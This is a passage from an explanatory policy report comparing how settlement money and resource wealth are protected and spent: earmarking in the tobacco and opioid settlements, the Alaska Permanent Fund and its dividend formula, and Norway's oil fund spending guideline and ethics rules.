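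### Does it help to settle the purpose first?

The two settlements suggest that earmarking does change what governments spend. Treatment alone received about 23 per cent of the opioid money that governments reported spending in 2024, while tobacco prevention gets about 10 per cent of settlement payments. The tobacco settlement did not state a purpose for the money, so states could spend it on whatever they needed most that year, much as Alaska did with its 1969 oil money before it had a permanent fund. Advocates could complain that states had broken a promise, but they had no clause in the agreement to cite. The opioid settlement does contain such a clause, which a Camden resident who objects to the street lighting can use.

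The comparison is rough, however, because the opioid figure is a share of money spent and the tobacco figure is a share of money received. Leaving out unspent opioid money makes the opioid settlements look better. Treating addiction also differs from preventing smoking, so a fairer comparison might include the tobacco money that states spent on treating smokers.

The settlements also differ in ways other than their wording. The states had sued the tobacco companies largely to recover medical costs they had already paid, so a legislature could reasonably treat the money as a refund. Local governments control nearly half of the opioid money, while tobacco payments went mainly to the states. Families who have lost someone to an overdose follow the opioid money closely, and journalists publish a database of how governments use it. The people who negotiated the opioid settlements had also seen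 what happened to the tobacco money. Some of these differences might have led governments to spend more money on addiction even if the settlements had not specified a purpose.

Neither settlement provides an estimate like Evans and Zhang's of what governments would have spent otherwise. A city could comply fully by spending every opioid dollar on treatment while cutting its own treatment budget by the same amount. The requirement probably makes outright diversion less common, but it may encourage officials to look for existing costs that fit the list.

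It's also too early to know whether the requirement will last. Local governments in Wisconsin began receiving opioid money in 2022, so 2025 was about their fourth year. States cut spending on tobacco prevention by 39 per cent in the ten years after their fourth year of tobacco payments, and it didn't return to its fourth-year level until 2025.

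## Why did Alaska's oil fund survive while its dividend formula did not?

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for leases at Prudhoe Bay, a huge oilfield on its Arctic coast. Like the tobacco settlement thirty years later, the money came without a stated purpose, and within a few years the state had spent most of it. Alaskans then created the Alaska Permanent Fund to save part of the state's later oil income, and it is now worth about $90 billion. Since 1982 the state has also paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, and for most of that time a formula set the amount. The fund lasted because the constitution protects its principal. The formula is only an ordinary law, and since 2016 governors and legislators have paid less than it requires without repealing it.

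### What voters protected in 1976

In April 1975, state representative Terry Gardiner wrote to Alaska's newspapers that people all over the state were asking, "What happened to the $900 million from Prudhoe Bay?" The journalist Larry Persily quotes the letter in slides for a 2026 policy forum and says the question helped build support for saving future windfalls (Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*). Much of the money had gone to ordinary public services, which isn't necessarily waste, but the state had no savings left from it, and far more oil money was coming.

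Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate its revenue to a special purpose, with a few exceptions, so the fund needed a constitutional amendment rather than an ordinary law. Voters approved one in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to *Fiscal Policy*, Johnston's (2026) summary of the same forum. The state must now put at least 25 per cent of its mineral royalties and similar income into the fund, and may use the principal only for income-producing investments. The Alaska Supreme Court said in a 2017 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the amendment was meant to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending of the oil money that people expected to "flood" the state.

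The amendment sends the fund's income to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law" and does not mention a dividend. According to the ballot summary, the state could spend that income. Voters therefore decided how to keep the money but left later legislators to decide how to use the earnings.

### The two accounts

The fund has two accounts, the principal and the earnings reserve, which its managers invest together. When they sell shares at a profit or collect rent on a building, the proceeds go into the earnings reserve. Each account gets a proportional share of the gains on assets the managers haven't sold yet.

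The legislature created the earnings reserve by ordinary law and can spend money from it by a simple majority, subject to the governor's veto. Spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, which two-thirds of each chamber would have to propose and voters would have to approve.

The constitution doesn't protect the principal from inflation. The principal doesn't keep its realised gains, so its purchasing power falls unless the legislature moves money into it from the reserve. The legislature has moved $27.6 billion to offset inflation, and another $8.3 billion in special deposits to help the fund grow, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*. But it made no inflation transfer in fiscal 2026, for the second year running, although the fund realised earnings of $8.19 billion that year, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*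 (2026). The untransferred money is still in the fund, but it sits in the reserve, which the legislature can spend by simple majority.

### The dividend and its formula

The legislature first tried to pay a dividend in 1980. Each adult would get one unit for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Alaska's highest court upheld the plan in *Williams v. Zobel*, but Dimond objected in a dissent that the first payment would be $1,050 for someone who had lived there since 1959 and $50 for a newcomer. Two residents who had arrived in 1978 appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it denied newer residents equal protection of the law.

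The state then paid every eligible resident the same amount. Persily describes the first cheque, for $1,000, as "an arbitrary, round number" that legislators chose. From 1983 the state followed a formula:

*total for dividends = ½ × 21% × the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years*

In 2016, for example, the fund's net income over the previous five years came to about $13.1 billion. The formula takes 21 per cent of that, or $2.75 billion, and allots half of it to dividends. That came to nearly $1.4 billion, or a little over $2,000 for each eligible resident.

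Net income under the formula includes gains only when they are realised, so the dividend depends partly on when the managers sell assets, as well as on how the fund performs. This mattered less when the fund held only bonds. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a former legislator who was elected governor in November, points out that it now also holds shares, property and private companies, whose returns swing much more (Alaska Public Media, *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race*, 2026). The $8.19 billion earned in fiscal 2026 would alone add about $860 million to the formula's dividend total in each of five years.

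### From a formula to an annual vote

For more than thirty years the state paid what the formula required, even when oil prices were low. In September 1999 it asked voters, in an advisory ballot, whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget after it had paid dividends and protected the fund against inflation. About 83 per cent said no.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and the state began to run large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, cutting the dividend to $1,022. The vetoed money stayed in the fund, so this wasn't a raid. Angela Rodell, who ran the fund at the time, said at the 2026 forum that the state had never explained to people what the cut was meant to achieve.

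Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the law required the fund to hand over nearly $1.4 billion for dividends whatever Walker did (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Their case relied on the words "unless otherwise provided by law". They said the dividend law did provide otherwise, so the money should go to residents without an appropriation that the governor could veto.

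The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), relying on the 1976 amendment's plain meaning and on what its drafters and voters had intended, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). The amendment's exception to the ban on dedicated revenue covered only the money going into the fund's principal. The legislature therefore had to appropriate dividends each year like any other spending, and the governor could veto them.

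The plaintiffs complained that a governor "can ignore mandatory, statutory language that requires dividend payments", as Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports, and that the legislature could do the same. They were right. When Parliament debated the sinking fund in 1733, William Shippen insisted that it would have to repeal the law before it could divert the money, but Alaska's legislators can leave the formula in the statute book and vote for a smaller amount, as they have done every year since the ruling.

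### The percent-of-market-value draw

A 2018 law let the state regularly spend the fund's earnings on public services as well as dividends. The law limits the yearly draw to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, down from 5.25 per cent at first. The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years, so the state knows the size of the draw well before the year begins.

For fiscal 2027, the calculation uses the fund's value at the end of each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025. The average was $79.9 billion, and 5 per cent of that is $4.0 billion. The previous year's draw was smaller, at $3.8 billion, because its average included the fund's 2020 value of $64.9 billion instead of its 2025 value of $84.7 billion.

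The averaging has worked as intended. The fund's value fell by about 7 per cent in fiscal 2022, but the draw rose in each of the next two years. The fund ended fiscal 2026 at $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), so the new draw is less than 4.4 per cent of that. The draw now supplies about two-thirds of the state's general fund revenue.

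But the limit is also an ordinary law, so a later legislature could draw more by a simple majority, as long as the earnings reserve has the money. The 2018 law didn't set how much of the draw should go to dividends, and it left the old formula in place. Legislators now have to divide one sum between cheques and public services every year.

The corporation puts dividends up to fiscal 2018 at $24.4 billion, and Persily puts all dividends up to this autumn at close to $32 billion. The difference suggests that dividends have taken about a quarter of the roughly $30 billion drawn since fiscal 2018.

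| Year | Dividend under the formula | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | a little over $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2025 | at least $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | about $3,800 | $1,000, plus a $200 energy payment |

The legislature set the 2025 amount in a budget bill, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). Adjusted for inflation, it was the lowest dividend up to then. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, reports that the extra $200 in 2026 came from unexpected oil revenue after the war in Iran pushed up prices. The formula figure for 2025 is a minimum, based on the draw and a comparison by Brad Keithley, a columnist who campaigns for the dividend. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, calculates that the formula payout would have exceeded half the draw by at least $190 million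 in every year since fiscal 2017.

The 2026 dividend shrank as the budget went through the legislature. A House committee approved about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from a separate savings account. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that the full House cut the dividend to about $1,500, which would cost roughly $1 billion. The leader of the Republican minority predicted that it would "just go down from there", and the final budget set it at $1,000.

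### Do dividends protect a fund?

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that people who received a yearly cheque would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. Roosevelt seems to have had the same idea about Social Security. A fund that only pays for government services has no such defenders, because few people know which services it pays for.

The best evidence for this idea comes from the years before 2016, when legislators mostly left the earnings reserve alone, even though the constitution didn't protect it and a simple majority could have spent it at any time. The 1999 vote shows why they might have been afraid to touch it. Dave Rose, the fund's first director, wrote that in the 1990s legislators "preferred to let our infrastructure fall apart" rather than look as if they were raiding the "dividend fund". But the state also had other savings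 to spend in those years, so legislators didn't really need the reserve until the deficits that followed 2014.

When legislators did have to choose, dividend supporters failed to protect the formula, but they seem to have kept the dividend itself alive. Kreiss-Tomkins, who says he believes in the programme, argues that even someone who doesn't would have to accept it, because no budget compromise can pass without it. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that Walker ran for governor again in 2026 on a plan to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person. The payments would have cost more than $6 billion. Walker wasn't among the four candidates in the November election.

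It's less clear that dividends protected the fund. Voters created it by a margin of about two to one, six years before anybody received a cheque, and the constitution would protect the principal even if the state had never paid a dividend. Texas, New Mexico, Wyoming and Norway have all kept large permanent funds without paying dividends. Dividend supporters also sometimes want the state to save less. The $3,800 dividend would have used nearly $1.5 billion of savings, although from a different account.

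Social Security recipients have protected their benefits much better than Alaskans have protected their dividend, perhaps partly because of who loses when a benefit is cut. Cutting Social Security would hurt retirees, and most of the savings would go to other people. In Alaska, the same residents receive the dividend and use the public services that compete with it for state money. Alaska also has no state income tax or general sales tax, and cutting the dividend helps some residents avoid such a tax. A well-paid resident might lose less from a $2,000 dividend cut than from an income tax. Keithley argues that high earners, oil companies and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere all gain when the state balances its budget by cutting dividends.

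So dividends can probably help protect money that the constitution doesn't, at least while the state has other ways to pay its bills, but they aren't a substitute for a legal limit. The part of Alaska's fund that voters protected in 1976 has survived. The dividend formula lasted only until the first serious budget crisis, even though hundreds of thousands of people had a direct reason to defend it.

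### Schools, maintenance and a spending cap

At the April forum, Representative Carolyn Hall argued that the dividend "asphyxiates" the state's ability to provide public services. The fiscal 2026 operating budget included $685 million for dividends, while the budget for construction and major repairs got $180 million. Alaska has put off $2.4 billion of maintenance, including $1.5 billion at the University of Alaska. Hall showed a chart in which a full dividend under the formula left nothing for most state departments, including public safety and the courts. That result depends on what the state pays for first, but a $3,800 dividend would cost about $2.5 billion, more than 60 per cent of the year's draw from the fund.

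Hall also acknowledged research showing that the dividend reduces poverty in Alaska by roughly 20 per cent, and said that it reaches rural communities in a way ordinary welfare programmes can't. She proposed pausing the dividend until the state can afford it, and spending the money on the services the constitution requires and on overdue repairs.

Will Stapp, a Republican representative from Fairbanks, was the only one of the five speakers to defend the dividend, which he treats as a spending cap. Because Alaskans pay almost no state taxes, a new programme seems free to them. If the programme visibly reduces everyone's cheque, legislators have to explain why it's worth the money. When a constituent asked Stapp to protect $7 million for childcare, he replied that the money was coming out of the constituent's own dividend. That is about $11 for each Alaskan who gets a cheque, an amount people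 can easily weigh against what the programme does.

Stapp doesn't think the state can afford the full formula dividend. He said it would take about $1.6 billion in new taxes or service cuts, and that none of his colleagues who publicly support a full dividend would go on record as supporting the taxes to pay for it. He himself opposes a statewide income or sales tax while the dividend exists. He had recently voted for the $1,500 dividend and showed the forum some of the abusive messages he received afterwards.

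The record doesn't show that the dividend firmly limits state spending. Since 2018 the state has spent most of the draw on public services by shrinking the cheques that were supposed to restrain it. Legislators might have spent even more without the dividend, but nobody can observe that. Voters who see only a smaller cheque, and don't know what the state bought with the rest, can't judge whether it was worth it. One constituent asked Stapp why a local elementary school was closing if the legislature had taken the dividend to fund education.

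That question is also a problem for Hall. The state has already kept far more of the fund's earnings than the formula would allow, yet it still has a repair backlog and schools that are closing. Some of this has other causes. Robert Myers, a state senator who also spoke, said the Fairbanks school district has lost a third of its students in 25 years. But money saved on dividends is fungible, like lottery profits, and nothing would make legislators spend it on schools or repairs. Myers said the state cut road maintenance by about $13 million in the same year that it struggled to find $70 million to qualify for federal construction money.

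Alaska also has to choose between dividends and schools partly because it chooses not to raise taxes. If the state needs another $600 million, it can cut the dividend by about $1,000 a person, which costs a family of four $4,000 whether it earns $40,000 or $400,000. An income tax could raise the same amount mostly from higher earners, including workers who fly in from other states. Hall is right that the dividend competes with public services, but cutting it hurts poor families more than almost any other way of raising the money would.

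### The single-account amendment

For more than twenty years the fund's trustees have wanted to merge its two accounts and add a limit on the draw to the constitution. Recent proposals would move the earnings reserve into the principal and cap the yearly draw at 5 per cent, using the same five-year average as now. Deven Mitchell, who runs the fund, told the Alaska Senate Finance Committee (2025) that legislators would need another constitutional amendment to exceed the cap. The Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*, a paper making the corporation's case, estimates that the constitution would protect 95 per cent of the fund, compared with about 73 per cent now. The legislature would no longer need to vote for inflation transfers, because earnings would stay in the fund until the state drew them.

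The merger would also prevent a long run of poor markets from stopping the draw. The state can currently draw only from the earnings reserve, which could run out even if the fund still held tens of billions of dollars in principal. The state would then lose its largest source of general revenue in a year when it probably needed it most.

Keithley opposes the merger on its own for the same reason. The state currently can't touch the principal when earnings run short, but with a single account it could keep drawing, and the principal would shrink. If investments earned nothing after inflation for five years, 5 per cent draws would reduce the fund's real value by more than a fifth. The amendment would therefore make a sudden raid much harder but make it easier to run the fund down slowly. A lower cap would help. Hall would prefer 4.5 per cent, and Stapp suggested 4.25 to 4.75. Myers cited figures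 from the fund's consultant, based on five-year periods over the past 30 years. A 5 per cent draw would have exceeded the fund's return after inflation in 14 of those periods, and a 4.5 per cent draw in 11. These counts leave out the size of the gains in the other periods, so they aren't enough to determine what the fund could afford in the long run.

Both of them support a single account, as did every speaker who addressed it, but disagreement over the dividend has kept it from passing. The merger requires a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of the 40 House members and 14 of the 20 senators. Persily explained at the forum that legislators who want the constitution to guarantee a dividend will block any merger without that guarantee, and opponents will block any merger that includes it. Fourteen House members can block an amendment, so if 14 insist on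 a guarantee and another 14 refuse to accept one, neither version can pass, even if all 40 members want a single account.

Persily would separate the two questions. But supporters of the dividend have a good reason to refuse, because they would lose their bargaining power once the merger passed. If the dividend had no guarantee, legislators could keep cutting it, and the state's own income from the fund would be more secure than before.

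Governor Mike Dunleavy tried to satisfy them in January 2026 with the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026). It combined a single account and a 5 per cent cap with a guarantee that residents would receive half of every draw without a legislative vote. Legislators could reduce the dividend only by reducing the state's own share by the same amount. For fiscal 2027, half the draw would be $2.0 billion, or a little over $3,000 a person. That is less than the formula would pay but well over $1 billion more than the state is paying, so the state would have had to cover the difference with taxes, spending cuts or savings.

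None of these proposals reached the voters. The House version of the simple merger went to the finance committee in May 2025 and stayed there, according to LegiList's *HJR 10* (2025). The Senate version also stalled in committee. Dunleavy's resolution got no further than its first referral, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The Senate did approve a different exception to the ban on dedicated revenue, voting 17 to 3 for a constitutional fund that could pay only for public education, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate advances constitutional amendment to establish education fund* (2026). Legislators would still have to find new revenue for it, and they could then cut existing school funding, as several states did with lottery money.

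Kreiss-Tomkins won the November election for governor with 50.8 per cent of the vote against three Republicans (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). The runner-up, Bernadette Wilson, won 28.1 per cent. She had promised in her official candidate statement (Wilson) to restore the full formula dividend, while Kreiss-Tomkins had suggested a dividend of $1,000 to $2,000 as a starting point. Democrats did well across the country that day for other reasons, so the result doesn't mean that Alaskans have given up on large dividends. Dunleavy won in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature didn't pay them.

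Kreiss-Tomkins plans to push for an amendment to protect the fund, and has said he would consider guaranteeing a dividend as part of a broader deal that includes new revenue. In 2021 he led a group of eight legislators from across the political spectrum that agreed on such a deal. The group recommended changing the state's spending limit and working towards a dividend of half the draw, but the full legislature never adopted the package.

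He will have a friendlier House than Dunleavy did, but probably not one that can pass an amendment without Republican help. The bipartisan coalition that runs the House kept control (Luchs, 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*). Three days after the election, *Incoming Alaska House majority coalition names House speaker, leadership positions* (Smith, 2026) put the coalition's expected size at 23 or more, short of the 27 votes an amendment needs. The coalition's members also disagree about the dividend. Neal Foster, one of its Democrats, cast the deciding committee vote for the $3,800 dividend, while Stapp, a Republican from the minority, voted to reduce it. Even if the new legislature agrees on an amendment, Alaskans probably won't vote on it until the next general election, in November 2028.

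## How has Norway limited spending from its oil fund?

Norway's parliament has mostly kept to a political guideline from 2001, under which the government spends roughly the oil fund's expected return after inflation. The constitution does not protect the fund, so parliament could lawfully spend all of it by a simple majority. The fund was worth about NOK 21,800 billion ($2.3 trillion) in October 2026, according to *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* (Stenlund, 2026). The guideline has kept yearly spending below 3 per cent of the fund in recent years, but that spending has still grown by half since 2024 because the fund has grown so quickly.

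### From the oilfields to the budget

The Norwegian state earns money from oil and gas through taxes on the companies, its own stakes in the fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company it mostly owns. All this income, after the state's costs, goes into the fund. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money only outside Norway. The fund now holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

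The government then draws up a budget that leaves out its oil income. Spending in this budget is higher than revenue, and the difference is the non-oil deficit. Parliament transfers enough money from the fund to cover it. So in any year:

*change in the fund = petroleum income − non-oil deficit + return on investments*

The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* proposed using NOK 579.4 billion of fund money that year, or 26.8 per cent of budget spending. That implies total spending of about NOK 2,160 billion, with taxes and other ordinary income paying for the remaining NOK 1,580 billion.

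This arrangement makes it hard for the government to borrow for ordinary spending while the fund grows. Suppose a government wants to spend an extra NOK 100 billion on railways without raising taxes. If the fund paid out a fixed amount each year, the government could borrow the money and say that it hadn't touched the fund, although the country would be NOK 100 billion deeper in debt. Norway's fund covers the whole non-oil deficit, so the railways would increase the transfer from the fund by NOK 100 billion. The US Social Security trust funds had no such link to the rest of the budget, which is why economists still argue about whether their surpluses added to saving.

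The link between the fund and the budget doesn't cover state lending, because loans don't count as spending. The state borrows money and lends it out, for example through its housing bank, and treats the loans as assets. If borrowers don't repay, the cost reaches the budget later.

Investing abroad keeps oil money out of Norway's small economy until parliament chooses to spend it. Such a large amount would otherwise push up prices and wages. Investing abroad also prevents ministers from using the fund to buy shares in struggling companies in their own districts.

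### A pension fund that isn't for pensions

The fund was called the Petroleum Fund until 2006. Its official name is now the Government Pension Fund Global, but it has no particular connection to pensions. Norway pays state pensions out of its ordinary budget, and no pensioner has a claim on the fund.

The money isn't earmarked for anything else either. In November 2026, Labour's minority government and its partners in parliament agreed to use NOK 7.4 billion more from the fund in 2027 than the government had proposed. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the deal's other terms, including cheaper diesel, dental care for people over 75, a NOK 499 monthly transport pass in every county, and continued Saturday newspaper delivery. The parties also gave up part of a planned tax cut, so it's impossible to tell which of these measures the oil money paid for.

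Norway's fund has no stated purpose, so it can't be subject to raids or substitution in the sense used for earmarked taxes. No ministry can claim the money, and no school budget gets cut on the grounds that the fund already pays for schools. Unlike the US trust funds, Norway's fund has saved an enormous amount without being committed to any particular service.

Some Norwegians would like the fund to have a clearer purpose. In 2025, seven civil society organisations brought together 56 people for the Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future, on how the country should use its wealth. The assembly recommended reserving a percentage of the fund for riskier investments in developing countries, and writing new guidelines for using the fund in the budget and in crises, according to bbc.bm. These recommendations don't bind parliament.

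### How the guideline developed

Parliament passed the law creating the fund in 1990, but the government made its first deposit only in 1996. Until then, the non-oil deficit had used up all the petroleum income.

By 2001 the fund was growing fast, and Jens Stoltenberg's first government proposed a guideline that the government should, over time, spend only the fund's expected real return. It estimated this return at 4 per cent a year after inflation. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely, and future Norwegians can spend as much from it as present ones.

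In 2017 Erna Solberg's government lowered the estimate to 3 per cent. By then Solberg and her finance minister, Siv Jensen, had moved more oil money into the budget than any of their predecessors, according to *Government reins in Oil Fund use* (Norway's News in English). The cut mostly removed room that governments hadn't been using. The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016) reported a few months before the change that they rarely used more than 3 per cent.

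The guideline lets spending vary from year to year because it applies to the structural non-oil deficit, an estimate of what the deficit would be in a normal year. In a recession, tax revenue falls and the actual transfer rises, but this doesn't count against the guideline. Governments may also deliberately spend more than 3 per cent in bad times and should spend less in good ones. After a large change in the fund's value, they are supposed to adjust spending over several years.

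### What 3 per cent is worth now

The government's original budget for 2027 would have used NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7 per cent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). These figures imply a fund of about NOK 22,500 billion. The November deal added NOK 7.4 billion, bringing planned spending to NOK 615.8 billion, still about 2.7 per cent. Three per cent would allow NOK 675 billion, so the parties have left about NOK 60 billion unused.

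The result depends on the date used to value the fund. At Stenlund's October figure of NOK 21,800 billion, 3 per cent of the fund would be NOK 654 billion, and the planned spending would be 2.8 per cent.

Norway spent about NOK 410 billion from its oil fund in 2024, or 2.6 per cent of the fund, according to the Norwegian Government's *The National Budget 2026*. The fund was worth NOK 21,300 billion in 2026, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*.

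| NOK billion | 2024 | 2026 (revised budget) | 2027 (after the November deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | about 15,800 | 21,300 | about 22,500 |
| 3 per cent of the fund | about 475 | 639 | about 675 |
| Fund money used | about 410 | 579 | 616 |
| Share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Between 2024 and 2027, the share of the fund that the government uses barely changes, but the amount rises by 50 per cent. Consumer prices rise by only about 9 per cent over the same period. A government can therefore follow the guideline every year and still increase its spending quickly, as long as stock markets keep rising.

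Investment decisions also affect how much the government can spend. The Norwegian Government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 white paper on the fund calls the share invested in equities the most important decision behind the country's financial wealth. That choice has paid off so far, but it has also made the budget depend heavily on foreign stock markets.

### A political agreement, with exceptions

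The law on the fund requires petroleum income to go into it and allows withdrawals only through budget transfers that parliament has approved. It sets no percentage limit on withdrawals. The spending guideline comes from a white paper that most parties accepted, so a government can exceed it without breaking the law. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund far better than anything in Norway does.

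Norwegian governments have exceeded the guideline's usual percentage several times. They spent more than 4 per cent in the first years after 2001, when the fund was small and markets were falling, and again in 2009 during the financial crisis. In 2020 they spent well above 3 per cent to support workers and businesses through the pandemic. Norway's overall budget balance, which includes oil income, fell to −2.6 per cent of GDP that year, the lowest since at least 1995, according to Trading Economics. The guideline allows extra spending in a crisis, and the share of the fund spent later came back down.

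However, it came back down partly because the fund grew, not because parliament made large cuts. The guideline has seldom forced anyone to do something unpopular. If the fund lost a third of its value and did not recover, NOK 616 billion would be about 4.1 per cent of what was left. To get back to 3 per cent, parliament would have to cut spending or raise other revenue by about NOK 166 billion, or nearly 8 per cent of the 2026 budget.

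Stoltenberg, now finance minister, has warned that stock markets could take many years to recover from a crisis like the one in 1973, according to MojaNorwegia, a news site for Poles in Norway. The ministry says governments should therefore use clearly less than 3 per cent in good times. Whether 2.7 per cent is clearly less is debatable, since the same spending would reach the limit if the fund fell by just 10 per cent.

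The guideline has probably lasted because the main parties all accept it and newspapers report the percentage with every budget. But the percentage is reliable only if the accounts behind it are. In the negotiations over the 2026 budget, the parties paid for some of their changes with more than NOK 5 billion from one-off income and reversed provisions for losses. Finanspolitikkutvalget's *Utvalgets pressemelding 2026* (2026), a statement from the official panel that advises on public finances, calls these selective changes to estimates that conflict with the guideline's intention. The amount was less than 1 per cent of the year's fund spending, but a new programme paid for with one-off income will need other funding the next year.

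### Has the fund made governments careless?

In January 2025 Martin Bech Holte, an economist who used to run McKinsey's Norwegian office, published *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), which became a bestseller. He argued that oil money lets politicians avoid hard choices, so they approve wasteful projects and put off reforms, while productivity grows slowly and workers take a lot of sick leave.

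Economists who disagreed pointed out that productivity growth has slowed in most rich countries, including those with no oil fund. Sick leave is also weak evidence against the fund, because Norwegian workers have had full sick pay since 1978, long before the fund existed. The fund may still have made that policy easier to keep.

Bech Holte's argument is stronger on the budget. Between 2024 and 2027, growth in the fund raised the 3 per cent limit by about NOK 200 billion a year. To raise that much in taxes, a government would have had to persuade voters that the new spending was worth it. The guideline limits how much a government takes from the fund but doesn't ensure that it spends the money well.

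Recent budgets appear more restrained than the 50 per cent increase suggests. The 2026 budget included NOK 85 billion of support for Ukraine, which is unrelated to domestic welfare spending. Fund spending is about 12.6 per cent of the trend size of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas, in both 2025 and the revised 2026 budget, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. The finance ministry expects the original 2027 budget to neither stimulate nor slow the economy. However, Blöchliger, in the OECD's 2026 survey, still describes Norway's fiscal policy as expansionary.

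Nobody can observe how Norway would have budgeted without the fund, so neither side can prove its case. The fund has probably made Norwegian governments less careful with money than they would have been if they had to raise it all through taxes. But they have still saved most of the windfall, unlike the Canadian province of Alberta, with which Norway is usually contrasted.

### Ethics and mission drift

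The fund's spending rules have changed little since 2001, but what it may invest in has changed a lot. In November 2004 the government set up a Council on Ethics to advise on whether companies breached the fund's ethical guidelines. The Council's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* describes how Parliament then gradually widened the grounds for excluding a company. In 2016 Parliament extended them to coal companies and companies responsible for unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions. In 2021 it extended them to cannabis producers, makers of submarines that can carry nuclear weapons, and companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious violations of the laws of war.

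From 2015 to 2025, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice, 13 of them because of the new rules. It excluded another 65 over coal without needing the council's advice. So about half of the exclusions were made on grounds that didn't exist in 2015.

This is an unusual kind of mission drift, because none of the money went to a different purpose and the exclusions affected a small share of the companies the fund could own. But a fund that began as a way to save had acquired a second goal, avoiding companies involved in serious ethical violations. In 2021 parliament agreed unanimously that this goal was as important as earning a return, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

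The two aims came into conflict in 2025. That August, the fund was heavily criticized for owning shares in Israeli companies linked to the war in Gaza, and it sold some of those shares. On the council's advice, it also sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery. The US government reacted strongly in early September, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear-weapons group ICAN Norge. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. The governor of Norges Bank, Ida Wolden Bache, later said that what strengthens confidence in the fund at home may weaken its position abroad, Devdiscourse reports in *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

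On 4 November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions so that the fund could remain a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Labour had proposed the suspension that same day, and no committee had examined the proposal.

Three days later, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance replaced the old guidelines. Its *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keeps the same list of unacceptable products and conduct. But the council now only tells Norges Bank which companies' products or conduct are on the list, and doesn't publish its assessments. The bank can talk to a company, vote at its meetings, or sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate. It can't exclude a company on ethical grounds, although it can readmit one it excluded earlier. The Local (2025)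 reports that the Socialist Left Party tried and failed to force the fund out of Israel during the 2026 budget talks.

Both the spending guideline and the ethical rules depended on political agreement, and the ethical rules had unanimous support as recently as 2021. Parliament may have broken its commitment to them because it suddenly had more to gain from doing so than in 2021, with so much of the fund in the United States and more than a quarter of the budget depending on the fund. The spending guideline hasn't yet faced similar pressure.

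A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed permanent rules on 15 October 2026. The council would still assess companies independently, but it would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, in practice the United States, Britain and France. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the committee would mostly keep the climate rules but let economic considerations override ethical ones.

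Stoltenberg finds it paradoxical that a NATO member refuses to invest in the companies behind NATO's nuclear deterrent. Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the proposals potentially the most serious setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in twenty years. The Socialist Left and the Greens, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, also oppose investing in nuclear weapons, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Labour could still pass the change because the right-wing Progress Party supports it, but some Labour members also oppose it.

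The government must hold a public consultation before it makes its own proposal to parliament. Stoltenberg has told the main trade union confederation that the new framework will apply from 2027 and follow UN and OECD standards for responsible business, according to a report for LO (2026). Until then the interim rules apply, and Norges Bank can't exclude more companies on ethical grounds.

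## Why were some wealth funds emptied while others held?

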